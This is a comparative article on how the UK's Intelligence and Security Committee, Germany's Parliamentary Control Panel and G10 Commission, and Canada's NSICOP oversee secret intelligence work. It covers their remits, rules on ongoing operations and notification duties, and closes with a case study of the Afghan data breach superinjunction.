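# Parliamentary oversight of secret executive action in the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada

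## The four oversight bodies and how they came about

In parliamentary oversight of secret executive action, a small group of legislators, or of people they appoint, examines what a government does out of public view. Most of this oversight concerns intelligence services. The United Kingdom, Germany and Canada have four oversight bodies between them. The UK has the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (ISC). Germany divides the work between the Parliamentary Control Panel, made up of members of the Bundestag (the federal parliament), and the G10 Commission, which decides whether the services may open letters and intercept calls and messages. Canada has the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP).

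Parliaments normally control governments in public. Ministers answer questions in an open chamber, committees hear witnesses on the record, and voters can follow both before the next election. This does not work for secret operations, because members cannot ask about an operation they have never heard of, and a member who guesses correctly will be refused a comment. Nor can the government brief the whole chamber, since a secret shared with all 650 members of the House of Commons will not last long. All three countries have settled on the same compromise of giving a few people access to secret information and requiring them to keep it secret.

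Members are legally bound to secrecy in all three countries. In the United Kingdom, the Official Secrets Act 1989 covers members of the ISC, according to the Independent Surveillance Review, a British expert panel. Germany's Control Panel Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, *Gesetz über die parlamentarische Kontrolle nachrichtendienstlicher Tätigkeit des Bundes*, 2009) requires members to keep secrets even after they leave the panel. Canada goes further by requiring members to hold a security clearance and swear an oath, under Justice Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017). They also cannot claim parliamentary privilege, the immunity of legislators for what they say in parliament, if they face proceedings over a leak.

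The drawback of this compromise is that everyone outside the oversight body must rely on colleagues who cannot show their evidence. The Control Panel's rules of procedure, the Bundestag's *Geschäftsordnung* (2018), justify this on the grounds that the members act for the whole Bundestag, because an absolute majority of it elected each of them. How far such trust is deserved depends on who chose the overseers, what they are allowed to see, and when they become involved.

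### Notification, prior approval and after-the-fact review

Notification means that the government tells the overseer about an action without asking for consent. The overseer can object but cannot stop the action. Under prior approval, the government may not act until an outside body has consented. In after-the-fact review, the overseer examines an action that has already been carried out.

The Control Panel depends heavily on notification from the German government, which must inform it comprehensively about the services' general activity and about events of particular importance. The G10 Commission has the power to approve interceptions in advance, while the ISC and NSICOP mostly review what has already happened.

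These roles overlap in practice. The Control Panel can also demand files, and the G10 Commission also checks what the services do with the data once they have it. Review after the fact can also cover operations that are still running. Porteous and Valiquet (2016), in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-22*, written for Canada's Library of Parliament, gave the example of the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency. It worked under ministerial authorisations that lasted a year, and a new one took effect as soon as the old one lapsed. A watchdog who examined an expired authorisation could therefore recommend changes to the continuing operation before the next renewal.

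Only prior approval can reliably prevent an action. It suits actions submitted to the overseer as separate requests, such as an order to tap one person's phone, much better than it suits a sprawling programme. Reviewers who examine an action afterwards can be more thorough because they know how it turned out, but they cannot undo it. Notification burdens a government least, and its value depends almost entirely on what the overseer can do with the information.

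### Committees of parliament and committees of parliamentarians

A committee of parliament is part of the legislature, and the chamber appoints its members and receives its reports. A committee of parliamentarians is also made up of legislators, but it sits outside the legislature, and the head of government chooses the members and receives their reports.

Under its Act, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) is not a committee of either House of Parliament or of both. Porteous and Valiquet described it as an administrative body, housed in the executive branch and "accountable to the prime minister alone". The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) had the same status until 2013, when it legally became a committee of Parliament.

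The distinction is easy to overstate. The British Prime Minister still nominates every member of the ISC, unlike the members of the select committees that shadow ordinary government departments. The Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee* adds that the ISC was created by an Act of Parliament, while select committees have no such basis. In Canada, section 21 of the NSICOP Act, in Justice Canada's consolidated text, requires the Prime Minister to lay each annual report before both Houses within 30 sitting days. The Prime Minister may first order the removal of passages that are protected by legal privilege or whose disclosure would harm national security, defence or international relations. "Accountable to the prime minister alone" is thus a fair description of who is in charge of NSICOP, but Parliament also receives its reports.

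### The United Kingdom: the ISC

Parliament created the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) in the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which also put MI6, the foreign intelligence service, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, on a statutory footing for the first time. According to the explanatory notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the committee's function under the 1994 law was to examine the agencies' expenditure, administration and policy. This was a modest remit that did not include operations. According to an older government web page, *Intelligence and security committee*, the Prime Minister originally appointed the nine members, received their annual report and laid it before Parliament with the sensitive parts removed.

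According to Porteous and Valiquet, the committee had been going beyond its original remit to work on operational matters since at least 1999. But it had no statutory right to the information, and the agencies were resisting its requests. The 2013 Act added operations to the ISC's remit, with conditions, and gave the two Houses the final say on membership.

That reform looks like part of a bargain in which the government offered more parliamentary scrutiny in return for more secrecy in court. The same Act let ministers put secret evidence before judges in civil trials. Ministers badly wanted this power because they had paid settlements to former Guantánamo detainees whose claims they said they could not contest in open court.

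Today the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (ISC) has nine members, drawn from the Commons and the Lords. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and each House appoints or rejects the nominees from its own ranks. Members elect their chair and leave office when Parliament dissolves. Most come from the Commons; Porteous and Valiquet found that, up to 2016, the committee had never had more than two peers at once. The ISC says it oversees eight organisations, including MI5 (the domestic security service), MI6, GCHQ, Defence Intelligence and the National Cyber Force. It reports directly to Parliament. It does not investigate individual complaints against the agencies, such as those about unlawful surveillance.

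### Germany: the G10 Commission and the Control Panel

German oversight began in 1956, when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer set up a group of trusted members of parliament to hear about the intelligence services. The Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Kontrollgremien* (2025), a chapter of its data handbook, notes that the group had no basis in law and rested on an informal understanding between the government and the parliamentary parties.

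The first statutory body was the G10 Commission, created when West Germany took over surveillance powers from the Western Allies. It is named after Article 10 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, which protects the privacy of letters, post and telecommunications. Until 1968 the Allies kept the right to intercept communications in West Germany for the security of their troops, a right that would lapse once German law provided for the task. That year the Bundestag amended Article 10 as part of its emergency legislation and passed the G10 Act. The amendment allowed the state to monitor people without telling them, and to replace their access to a court with review by bodies that parliament appoints. The G10 Commission differs so much from the other three bodies because it substitutes for a judge and therefore decides cases.

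The Control Panel appoints the commission's five members and five deputies (four of each until 2021), who need not belong to the Bundestag. They take instructions from nobody and rule on whether each interception by the three federal services is necessary and lawful. They also oversee how the services process and use the data, and whether the person concerned is ever told. Unlike the ISC, the commission also takes complaints from citizens.

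A committee to oversee the services as a whole took ten years longer. In May 1969 a Bundestag inquiry into how the services worked together on counter-espionage recommended anchoring parliamentary control in a new article of the constitution. According to the Bundestag's research service, members discussed giving an oversight committee the powers of a committee of inquiry but dropped the idea. An ordinary statute created the committee instead, on 11 April 1978. The year before, the magazine *Der Spiegel* had revealed that the domestic service had bugged the home of Klaus Traube, a nuclear industry manager whom it wrongly suspected of helping terrorists. The timing suggests that the affair helped bring about the statute.

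The new body was at first called the Parliamentary Control Commission. The motion that set it up, the Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Kontrollkommission* (1978), came from all the parliamentary groups and listed eight members, including Helmut Kohl, then leader of the opposition and later chancellor; Franz Josef Strauß, who led the Bavarian conservatives; and Herbert Wehner, who led the Social Democrats in the chamber. The parties evidently thought that secrets of this kind should go to their leaders. A 1999 law widened the body's powers.

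Germany's parliamentary oversight panel gained constitutional rank in 2009, at the end of a three-year Bundestag inquiry into the foreign service's conduct after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The new Article 45d, titled *Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium*, has two sentences. The first provides for the Bundestag to appoint a panel to oversee the federation's intelligence activity, and the second leaves the details to a federal law. The Humanistische Union's *Vertrauen statt Kontrolle* ("Trust instead of control", 2010) questioned the change, pointing out that the constitution had never before expressly mentioned the secret services. The new article therefore gave constitutional standing to the services as well as to the panel.

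The latest big change to the panel itself dates from 2016. The bill before the Bundestag specified which kinds of event the government must report and created a Standing Representative, a full-time official who investigates on the panel's behalf. The heads of the services must now also appear before the panel in public once a year. Leisegang (2026), in *Operieren in der Grauzone*, reported on the tenth of these hearings, on 5 October 2026, where the service heads asked for considerably wider powers.

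Scandal drove much of this, as politicians themselves admit. In a paper for the Bundestag (2020), the liberal Free Democrats wrote that exposed failures had supplied the momentum for reform. They named the murders by the neo-Nazi National Socialist Underground, the US National Security Agency's spying in Germany, and the services' part in the case of Anis Amri, who attacked a Berlin Christmas market. Amri's case can only have contributed to later demands, because he struck on 19 December 2016, after the Bundestag had passed that year's reform. The first two cases do fit the dates, and the paper reasonably complains that closing the remaining gaps should not have to wait for the next scandal.

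The Bundestag elects the Control Panel and sets its size at the start of each term. A candidate needs the votes of a majority of all members of the Bundestag. The panel had eight members in the term that began in 1990, 11 in the 2009 term and 13 in the 2021 term. It oversees three services: the Federal Intelligence Service (BND), which works abroad; the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, which works domestically; and the Military Counterintelligence Service. It reports to the Bundestag at least twice per term. Oversight of the services' money falls largely to a separate panel drawn from the budget committee, which has approved their secret budgets since 1986.

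### Canada: NSICOP

Canada took the longest. In 1981, a commission of inquiry led by the judge David McDonald recommended a joint parliamentary committee after examining break-ins, a barn burning and other illegal acts by the security service of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The government created a new civilian intelligence service in 1984 and appointed outsiders to review it. A bill to create a committee of parliamentarians followed in November 2005, days before the government fell, and lapsed when Parliament was dissolved. Another attempt, listed in myparliament.ca's *Bill C-551* (2013), never reached second reading.

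The next attempt, Bill C-622, would have created an Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament and made the signals intelligence agency more accountable. The Commons debated it barely a week after a gunman killed a soldier in Ottawa and stormed the Parliament building in October 2014. In a later speech, published on openparliament.ca, its sponsor agreed with a Twitter user who had called it the worst-timed private member's bill in Canadian history. Members voted it down by 142 to 120 on 5 November, according to myparliament.ca's *Bill C-622* (2014).

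In 2015 the Liberals, then in opposition, voted for a Conservative anti-terrorism law that gave the intelligence service new powers, and promised to add parliamentary oversight if they won the election. After winning, they introduced Bill C-22 in June 2016, which finally created the committee. The minister in charge and the prospective chair had talks in France, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and seem to have liked the British model best. Porteous and Valiquet noted that the Canadian bill most closely resembled the ISC as it had been before 2013, when Britain abandoned that design.

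Government members argued that the bill would end Canada's "laggard status" in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. One opponent of the bill conceded this point in the House of Commons. By the final day of debate, every opposition party opposed the bill, so only the governing party supported a committee meant to lift national security above party politics.

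The Act received royal assent on 22 June 2017. It provides for a chair and up to ten other members, two more than the bill had proposed. No more than three may be senators and no more than eight may be MPs, of whom at most five may belong to the governing party. Ministers cannot serve. The Governor in Council, in practice the cabinet, appoints the members and designates the chair on the Prime Minister's recommendation. The Prime Minister must first consult the leaders of the other recognised parties about their own MPs. Although NSICOP depends on the executive for its appointments, it has a wider remit than the other bodies. It may review national security or intelligence activity in any federal department, though a minister can block the review of an ongoing operation.

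### The four bodies side by side

The four bodies work alongside the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) and Intelligence Commissioner, and Germany's Independent Control Council. The Council is a court-like authority that oversees foreign surveillance. Rath (2026) reported in *Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung* that the German government wanted to strengthen it through an intelligence reform, which the Bundestag passed on 13 November 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*).

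| Body | Size | Who appoints | Remit | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC (1994, reformed 2013) | Nine, from both Houses | Each House, from the Prime Minister's nominees | Eight intelligence and security organisations | Parliament |
| Control Panel (1978, in the constitution since 2009) | Varies by term; 13 in the term that began in 2021 | The Bundestag, by a majority of all its members | Three federal intelligence services | The Bundestag |
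| G10 Commission (1968) | Five members and five deputies | The Control Panel | Interception of post and telecommunications by the three services | Nobody; it rules on ministers' orders |
| NSICOP (2017) | A chair and up to ten others, from both Houses | The Governor in Council, on the Prime Minister's recommendation | National security and intelligence activity in any federal department | The Prime Minister, who lays the reports before Parliament |

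## Which secret activities an overseer may examine

An overseer's remit is the range of organisations, activities and periods it may examine. A law can define this remit by organisation, naming the agencies the overseer watches, or by function, naming a kind of activity and covering everyone who carries it out. The law must also specify whether the overseer may examine ongoing operations or only those that have ended.

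The United Kingdom and Germany rely on lists of organisations to define what their overseers may examine, while Canada defines its committee's remit by function. A list is easy to apply, since nobody can dispute that MI5 is on it. But governments reorganise, and secret work that moves to an unlisted office falls outside the remit even if nobody intended that. A functional remit still covers the work after it moves, but it leads to arguments about what counts as national security.

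### The British and German lists

Section 2 of the *Justice and Security Act 2013* names only MI5, MI6 and GCHQ as agencies for the ISC to oversee. The committee may also oversee other government activities related to intelligence or security, but only those set out in a Memorandum of Understanding between the Prime Minister and the ISC. According to the Act's official notes, this provision was added because parts of the Cabinet Office, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence also did intelligence work. The Prime Minister and the committee must both agree to any change to the Memorandum.

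The Memorandum, printed in the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2013-2014* (2021), adds four units to the three agencies. Two are in the Cabinet Office. The National Security Secretariat coordinates security policy, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation assesses intelligence for ministers. The other two are Defence Intelligence and the Home Office's counter-terrorism office, now called Homeland Security Group. At the Ministry of Defence, the Memorandum covers offensive cyber operations and the strategic intelligence work of the Chief of Defence Intelligence, but not general military operations. This exclusion was later relevant to the ISC's inquiry into a 2015 drone strike in Syria.

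In April 2020, the National Cyber Force became the eighth organisation that the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees. According to the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), this required only a letter from the Foreign and Defence Secretaries. Since the Memorandum already covered offensive cyber operations, which the new force carries out, the letter may mainly have confirmed the committee's existing remit.

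The ISC can still seek evidence from departments missing from the list, because it may invite any minister or senior official to appear. From July 2025 it investigated the security implications of a proposed new Chinese embassy in London. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) reported taking evidence from officials at the Foreign Office, whose own work the Memorandum does not place under its oversight. However, the Memorandum names the Foreign Secretary among the ministers responsible for supplying information, so the committee had a stronger basis for seeking evidence there than it would have at the Department for Education, for example.

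In Germany, Article 45d of the Basic Law refers to the federation's intelligence activity in general, but the Control Panel Act limits the Control Panel's oversight to the three federal intelligence services. The panel therefore does not oversee similar activity by other bodies. The Federal Criminal Police Office, for example, can tap phones and hack into computers to prevent terrorist attacks, and the armed forces have their own units for intercepting foreign military communications. The Bundestag's interior and defence committees can question ministers about such work.

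The G10 Commission's remit has the same limit. Police officers who want to tap a phone apply to a judge instead, so there is still an independent check on the surveillance. The gap in oversight matters more for secret activity that needs no court order, where the alternative to the Control Panel may be an ordinary committee with far less access to secrets.

The German list is harder to change than the British one because it is part of a statute, so adding a fourth service would require a majority in the Bundestag. A British Prime Minister could add a unit immediately with the ISC's consent, but can also keep it off the list indefinitely by withholding agreement.

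### Canada's remit by function

Section 8(1) of the NSICOP Act lets the Canadian committee review national security and intelligence activity in any federal department, as well as the laws, policies, administration and finances that make up the framework for that activity. Ministers may also refer matters to the committee. The Act defines a department to include the armed forces, so the committee's remit does not depend on an up-to-date list of intelligence units.

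A review that NSICOP announced in June 2026 shows the advantage of being able to examine several agencies together. CP24's *Intelligence committee scrutinize Canada's ability to spy overseas* (2026) reported that members were examining how effectively Canada collects foreign intelligence, a job that no single agency does alone. The Communications Security Establishment intercepts electronic communications, Global Affairs Canada contributes diplomatic reporting, and the military gathers intelligence for defence. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service may investigate threats such as terrorism abroad, but may gather intelligence on foreign countries' intentions and capabilities only inside Canada.

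To examine the whole system, an overseer with a British-style remit would need every one of these bodies on its list. NSICOP can follow the subject across all of them. If Canada created the new foreign spy agency its politicians are debating, the agency's work would fall within NSICOP's remit from the first day, without an amendment or a letter from a minister.

The breadth of the Canadian mandate has drawbacks. The Act does not define national security, which leaves room for a department to argue that a programme is really about trade, policing or research. The committee may examine almost any secret programme, but it has to choose among them because its part-time members can complete only a few reviews a year. The Canadian model usefully ensures that a secret programme can be examined, but the committee will still miss any programme that none of its members thinks of.

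### Operations that are still running

British law bars the ISC from examining ongoing operations, with two exceptions. Under section 2(3) of the 2013 Act, the committee may normally consider a particular operational matter only if it and the Prime Minister are both satisfied that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation and is of significant national interest. These conditions do not apply if the Prime Minister asks the committee to consider the matter, or if an agency or department volunteers information about it, in which case the committee may consider only that information.

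Deciding when an operation has ended can be difficult. Under the Memorandum, the Prime Minister and the ISC consider whether the operation has achieved its main objectives, or whether there is no longer a reasonable prospect of further activity to achieve them in the near future. The Memorandum calls this "a matter of judgement" for both, and they may disagree. When a finished operation is closely linked to a later one, the ISC may examine the finished one unless this would jeopardise the later one.

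Agencies sometimes run their entire intelligence effort against a country under a single code word for many years. If that counted as one ongoing operation, the committee might never be able to examine any of it, so a footnote in the Memorandum allows such efforts to fall within the committee's remit.

The requirement of "significant national interest" is looser. An operation meets it if it raises issues of wider significance, or serious questions about an agency's conduct, competence, resources or policy. Likely interest from Parliament or the public also counts. This covers most of the cases a committee would want to pursue, but the procedure favours the government. The Prime Minister nominates the National Security Adviser and a deputy to consider whether the conditions are met. The adviser's work is within the ISC's remit, so an official whom the committee oversees helps to decide what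 it may see. The Prime Minister must also be satisfied that the conditions are met, and can stop the committee from using this route by refusing.

The bar on examining current operations is less strict in practice. In July 2025, the day after the government disclosed a secret scheme to relocate Afghans to Britain, the former defence secretary Ben Wallace suggested on BBC radio that the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (ISC) could not look at current operations. The ISC contradicted him within hours, saying that it had no right to require information about them but had examined them "on numerous occasions" with ministers' agreement. In a press notice that October, the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) described ongoing operations as a "limited exception" to its power to demand information.

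The committee did not say which operations these were, so outsiders cannot tell whether ministers shared difficult cases or comfortable ones. Ministers have an incentive to share an operation that is going well, or one for which they want cross-party support. To examine an operation that has gone badly wrong but is still under way, the ISC depends on the goodwill of the people it would be investigating.

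Canadian law has the opposite default. Under section 8(1)(b), NSICOP may review an ongoing operation unless the appropriate minister determines that the review would be "injurious to national security". The minister must give the committee the decision and the reasons for it. Once the review would no longer cause harm, or the operation is over, the minister must tell the committee that it can go ahead. NSICOP's annual report must also state how many times ministers used this power in the previous year.

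Canada's rule is the better one because it is aimed at the harm a review might do. Some reviews of current operations would be harmless, and Canadian law allows them unless a minister blocks them, whereas the British committee needs a request from the government or information provided voluntarily. The Canadian minister must also make a recorded decision to block a review. Nobody outside government can overturn that decision, because section 31 makes it final and bars the committee from challenging it in court, although members may note their dissatisfaction in a report.

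German law has no comparable limit on overseeing ongoing operations. The government's duty to inform the Control Panel covers them, as does the G10 Commission's power over interceptions. The government can refuse information on other grounds, but none of these depends on whether an operation has finished.

### How the British list fell out of date

While the 2013 Act was before Parliament, the government promised that the ISC would oversee "substantively all of central Government's intelligence and security activities", then and in the future. Ministers chose to list these activities in a memorandum. In January 2013 the security minister explained to MPs that departments reorganise and pass functions to one another, and that a memorandum "can be changed much more easily than primary legislation".

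The change they had foreseen came in 2018, when the government adopted the Fusion Doctrine, a policy of using economic, diplomatic and other tools alongside the intelligence agencies to protect national security. Security work spread to teams in departments that had done little of it before, including those for business and education. The government did not add these teams to the Memorandum. In its report of December 2025, the Intelligence and Security Committee complained that nobody had updated the Memorandum since its publication 12 years earlier.

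The best-known case is the Investment Security Unit, which advises on whether foreign takeovers and investments threaten national security. Parliament created it through the National Security and Investment Act 2021, and the government left the House of Commons committee for the business department to scrutinise it. Ministers later moved the unit into the National Security Secretariat, which the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees, but the business committee continued to scrutinise the unit.

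This arrangement has some merit, because members of a business committee know about takeovers and can question ministers in public about decisions that affect companies and jobs. But the unit works with the intelligence agencies, and the business committee has no routine access to classified information. The ISC points out that it has the secure computers, storage and vetted staff for this work, and that select committees do not. Both committees could oversee the unit, each examining the part it is equipped to see. The Memorandum already covers the Secretariat's activities on intelligence and security matters, so the government's position is hard to reconcile with the text it agreed in 2013.

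The business committee has meanwhile taken on more work. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported in September that the business committee was about to become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, after the science department closed.

In 2023 the Lords tried to force an update through the National Security Bill, which created new powers against hostile states. They passed an amendment requiring the Prime Minister to revise the Memorandum to reflect any changes in intelligence or security activity that resulted from the bill. The government objected in May. It argued that the 2013 Act already contained the power to amend the Memorandum, and that adding a duty might give the false impression that the ISC needed explicit legislation before it could propose a change (Parallel Parliament, *Julian Lewis*, 2023).

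The security minister, Tom Tugendhat, gave a similar answer in June. In Parallel Parliament's *National Security Bill Debate* (2023), he maintained that the two sides could already revise the Memorandum by agreement and that primary legislation was the wrong way to do it. These procedural arguments do not explain why the government had left the list alone for ten years, or why any of the new security teams should be outside it. The power to make changes by agreement is also of little use to the committee if the government will not agree. Ministers had originally presented the flexibility of a memorandum as a way to keep the remit current, but they were now using it to argue against a duty to update the remit.

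The government then offered a weaker amendment, which became section 93 of the National Security Act 2023. It requires the Prime Minister and the ISC to start considering, within six months, whether to alter or replace the Memorandum. They need not change anything, and the duty covers only changes arising from that Act, so it does not extend to the Investment Security Unit.

The relevant part of the Act came into force in December 2023, but the Deputy National Security Adviser did not write to invite the committee's views until the following May. A ministerial answer in *Intelligence and security committee* dates the letter to 23 May 2024, while the ISC dates it to 28 May. By 28 May, Parliament had stopped sitting for the general election, and the committee ceased to exist two days later. The new committee did not meet until December. By May 2025, the government was offering to consider any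 response from the committee, and the ISC was still hoping for an update from the government.

A wider review followed the ISC's meeting with the Prime Minister in July 2025, its first with any Prime Minister in more than ten years. According to the ISC's *Press Notice Following the Committee's Meeting with the Prime Minister*, both sides committed to making sure that the committee's scope and remit allowed it to do its work.

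The government's reorganisation of defence intelligence that December created a new difficulty for the list. The Ministry of Defence's *UK launches new Military Intelligence Services as hostile threats surge* announced that all defence intelligence units, including those of the navy, army and air force, would come under one organisation for the first time. A minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2025) expected it to be fully operational in the third quarter of 2026.

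The Memorandum covers the "strategic intelligence activities" of the Chief of Defence Intelligence, but it is unclear how far this includes the work of units that used to belong to the individual services. Much of such units' work supports operations in the field, which the Memorandum excludes. The ISC should be told of relevant announcements "in good time", but the Memorandum gives it no right to be consulted about a reorganisation that changes what it oversees.

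On 20 April 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis confirmed, in an answer published in *Intelligence and security committee*, that officials were reviewing the Memorandum after discussions with the committee. The public record shows no outcome since then. The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 30 November confirms that Andy Burnham has since become Prime Minister, so any new text needs the consent of a Prime Minister who was not in office when the review began.

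The ISC wants it made clear that the list of bodies in the revised Memorandum is not exhaustive. It says its remit already covers all intelligence and security activity across government. That is a doubtful reading of the 2013 Act, which limits the committee to the three agencies and whatever the Memorandum sets out. But the Act refers to "activities" and does not require the Memorandum to list organisations. The Prime Minister and the ISC could therefore give the committee something close to Canada's functional remit without a new law, by agreeing on a broader description in the Memorandum.

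## How an overseer learns that something secret has happened

An overseer cannot examine a secret matter, even one within its remit, until somebody tells it that the matter exists. In July 2025 the ISC's chair, Lord Beamish, explained why his committee had never requested the government's papers on a leak of Afghans' personal data. It could not have asked for them, he said in The Independent's *Intelligence committee demands to know why ministers kept them in the dark*, because "we did not know about them". The committee had strong legal powers to demand such papers but could not use them for almost two years because it did not know about the leak.

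Overseers in all three countries rely mainly on the government to tell them about secret action. The countries differ in how strictly the law requires the government to do so, and in what an official can do when it doesn't.

### What governments must report without being asked

In Britain, the 2013 Act obliges the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ to give the ISC information unless a minister decides otherwise, but only when the committee asks. Under the Memorandum of Understanding, the government should also volunteer information, keeping the committee "fully and promptly informed". That phrase is broad and sets no deadline, and the officials who hold a secret decide what it requires of them. The Act provides no penalty for failing to tell the committee. If the committee finds out later, it can complain to the Prime Minister and to Parliament.

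Germany puts the duty in a statute. Section 4 of the Control Panel Act requires the government to inform the panel "umfassend" (comprehensively) about the services' general activity and about "Vorgänge von besonderer Bedeutung", or events of particular importance. The 2016 reform added examples of such events:

- significant changes in the assessment of Germany's external or internal security;
- matters inside a service that seriously affect how it does its job;
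- individual incidents that are the subject of political debate or press coverage.

The last example is odd because it obliges the government to tell the panel about things members can already read in the newspaper. It entitles them to an explanation once a story has broken, which is worth having, but it does not help them learn of events before the press does. The second example is more useful because it covers failures that a service would prefer to deal with privately. The list is also open-ended, so the government cannot defend its silence merely by pointing out that an event is not on it.

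The Act, as amended in 2016, sets no deadline for reporting an event. The panel must meet at least once a quarter, and any member can call a meeting, so the government has regular occasions to report an event but does not have to do so at the next meeting. The rules on interception are stricter and require the responsible ministry to report to the panel at least every six months.

If the German government breaks its duty to inform the parliamentary oversight panel, the panel can take it to the Federal Constitutional Court. Neither the United Kingdom nor Canada allows such a case. But two thirds of the panel's members must agree, and the governing parties normally hold most of the seats, so some of the government's own supporters would have to join in suing it. The duty also falls on the government, which can pass on only what the intelligence services tell it. In 2015, an affair broke over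 search terms that Germany's foreign intelligence service had run for the US National Security Agency. It began with staff who had not reported a problem to their own leadership.

Canada's NSICOP Act does not oblige ministers to tell the committee about a secret programme it has never heard of. They must supply information "in a timely manner", but only after the committee requests it. The information they must volunteer mostly concerns the committee's own work, such as the reasons for blocking a review. A few other laws fill part of the gap. For instance, under a 2019 Act on mistreatment by foreign states, NSICOP receives the government's directions on exchanging information that might lead to torture or come from it. When the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service reports that an employee may have broken the law, a copy goes to NSIRA, the expert review agency, not to NSICOP.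 NSIRA may share what it knows with the committee.

On paper, Germany has the best rule and Canada the weakest. Outsiders can follow the failure of the British rule most closely, because a court order that hid the failure eventually ended.

### The Afghan data breach and the order that hid it

The Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy (ARAP) opened in April 2021 to Afghans whose work with British forces had put them in danger. The Ministry of Defence ran it, at first largely on spreadsheets. In February 2022 an official trying to establish who qualified sent one of these spreadsheets to a trusted contact outside government. The file appeared to cover about 150 people but also held hidden data on thousands more, 18,714 applicants in all, according to Forces News' *Watchdog to investigate intelligence community's role over Afghan data breach*. The breach also exposed more than 100 British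 nationals, including members of the special forces and MI6.

The ministry did not know about the data breach for eighteen months. In August 2023, somebody posted part of the data in a Facebook group and claimed to have 33,000 lines of it. A volunteer who helped Afghans with their applications, whom MPs later called Person A, was among the first to raise the alarm. According to *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), the campaign group AfghanEvac's account of the parliamentary inquiry, caseworkers in Pakistan told her that there was "no cause for concern".

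Two media outlets contacted the ministry about the story that same month and agreed not to publish until it could protect the people affected, Forces News reported. In September the ministry applied to the High Court for an injunction. Mr Justice Robin Knowles granted a superinjunction, which forbids people to reveal even that the order exists. He made it "against the world", so it bound anyone who learned of it, not just the two outlets. He set it to run until the beginning of December.

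The government wanted secrecy because it believed that the Taliban would try to get the data and hunt down the people in it. It wanted time to work out who was in danger and how to help them. If it was right about the threat, publicity could have led to deaths. The order also spared ministers embarrassment, but nobody has shown that this was their aim.

But the courts extended the order several times, and while it was in force the ministry's response grew into a major programme. Ministers created a secret scheme, the Afghanistan Response Route, for people in the dataset who did not qualify under ARAP but seemed to be at especially high risk. A Cabinet decision in December 2023 covered around 200 applicants, or roughly 1,600 people including their families. By March 2024 the offer had widened to about 2,300 applicants and their families. By October the government was planning for about 3,000,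 and around 24,000 relocations in total.

The route never reached that size. AfghanEvac cites the National Audit Office's later figure of 7,355 people eligible for resettlement through the route because of the breach. The ministry estimated the total cost of resettling them at about £850 million, of which it had spent about £400 million by July 2025. The auditors said they lacked the evidence to be confident in the £850 million estimate because the ministry had not recorded the route's costs separately.

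Poor bookkeeping was one effect of the secrecy. The Defence Committee, quoted in EIN's *Defence Committee examines Afghan data breach*, also concluded that decisions made under the injunction about numbers, housing and pace had helped determine the cost, and that these decisions received "limited democratic, audit or public scrutiny". A minister who wants to move thousands of people into British towns would normally have to defend the plan to MPs whose constituents live there.

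### Who knew and who did not

The government did tell one leading opponent. John Healey told the Commons in July 2025 that a minister had briefed him on 12 December 2023, when he was shadow defence secretary, and had served him with the superinjunction at the start of the meeting. He said in the same statement that other members of the new Cabinet had learned of the breach, the route and the superinjunction only when they took office after the 2024 election (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 15th July 2025*, 2025).

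Healey's briefing shows the limits of notifying a single politician. He could not discuss what he had heard with colleagues, and he had no staff with access to the underlying intelligence. Parliamentary privilege would normally protect an MP who raised such a matter in the chamber, even if a court had banned its disclosure. But MPs who did not know about the matter could not raise it, and the few who did know had reason to fear that speaking would get people killed.

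The order also blocked the informal routes by which news of trouble usually reaches Parliament, such as a campaigner ringing an MP or a committee taking up a newspaper story. It bound the newspapers, and UK Defence Journal's *Committee release data breach whistleblower testimony* reported that the government later served it on Person A, who had raised the alarm. Several journalists therefore knew about the secret when the committee that Parliament had set up to hear such secrets was unaware of it.

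In May 2024 the High Court ruled that the superinjunction should end. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on 26 June, eight days before the general election, so the public voted without knowing about the route. After the election Healey, by then Defence Secretary, asked for a review, which Paul Rimmer, a former senior civil servant, carried out in the first half of 2025. Rimmer concluded that having the dataset was unlikely to "profoundly change the existing risk profile" of the people in it. He thought the Taliban cared more about who was resisting them now than who had worked for the British. The High Court gave the review decisive weight and lifted the order on 15 July 2025. The people whose data the ministry had lost received notice the same day.

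### Why the ISC was not told

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) also heard about the breach that day, in a letter from defence ministers. Two days later it used its statutory powers to demand the assessments by Defence Intelligence and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, along with the classified version of Rimmer's review. In its *Press Notice* (2025), the committee also asked why the government's barrister had advised the Court of Appeal that material on the data loss could not be shared with the ISC. Beamish said that one of the judges had suggested sharing it.

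The explanations for not telling the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament about the breach are poor. Ben Wallace, the defence secretary when the breach came to light, misdescribed the committee's access to current operations in a radio interview. He also suggested there that Defence Intelligence dealt with the committee voluntarily, and the committee replied that there was "nothing voluntary about it". Fear of a leak is also a poor reason, because the members routinely read highly classified papers.

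The committee slightly overstated its case, however, when it said that the classification or sensitivity of material was no ground for withholding it. Sensitivity alone is not a ground, but the 2013 Act lets a minister withhold sensitive information if disclosing it to the committee would be against the interests of national security. No minister is known to have made that decision here, and the ISC could not make a request for a minister to refuse.

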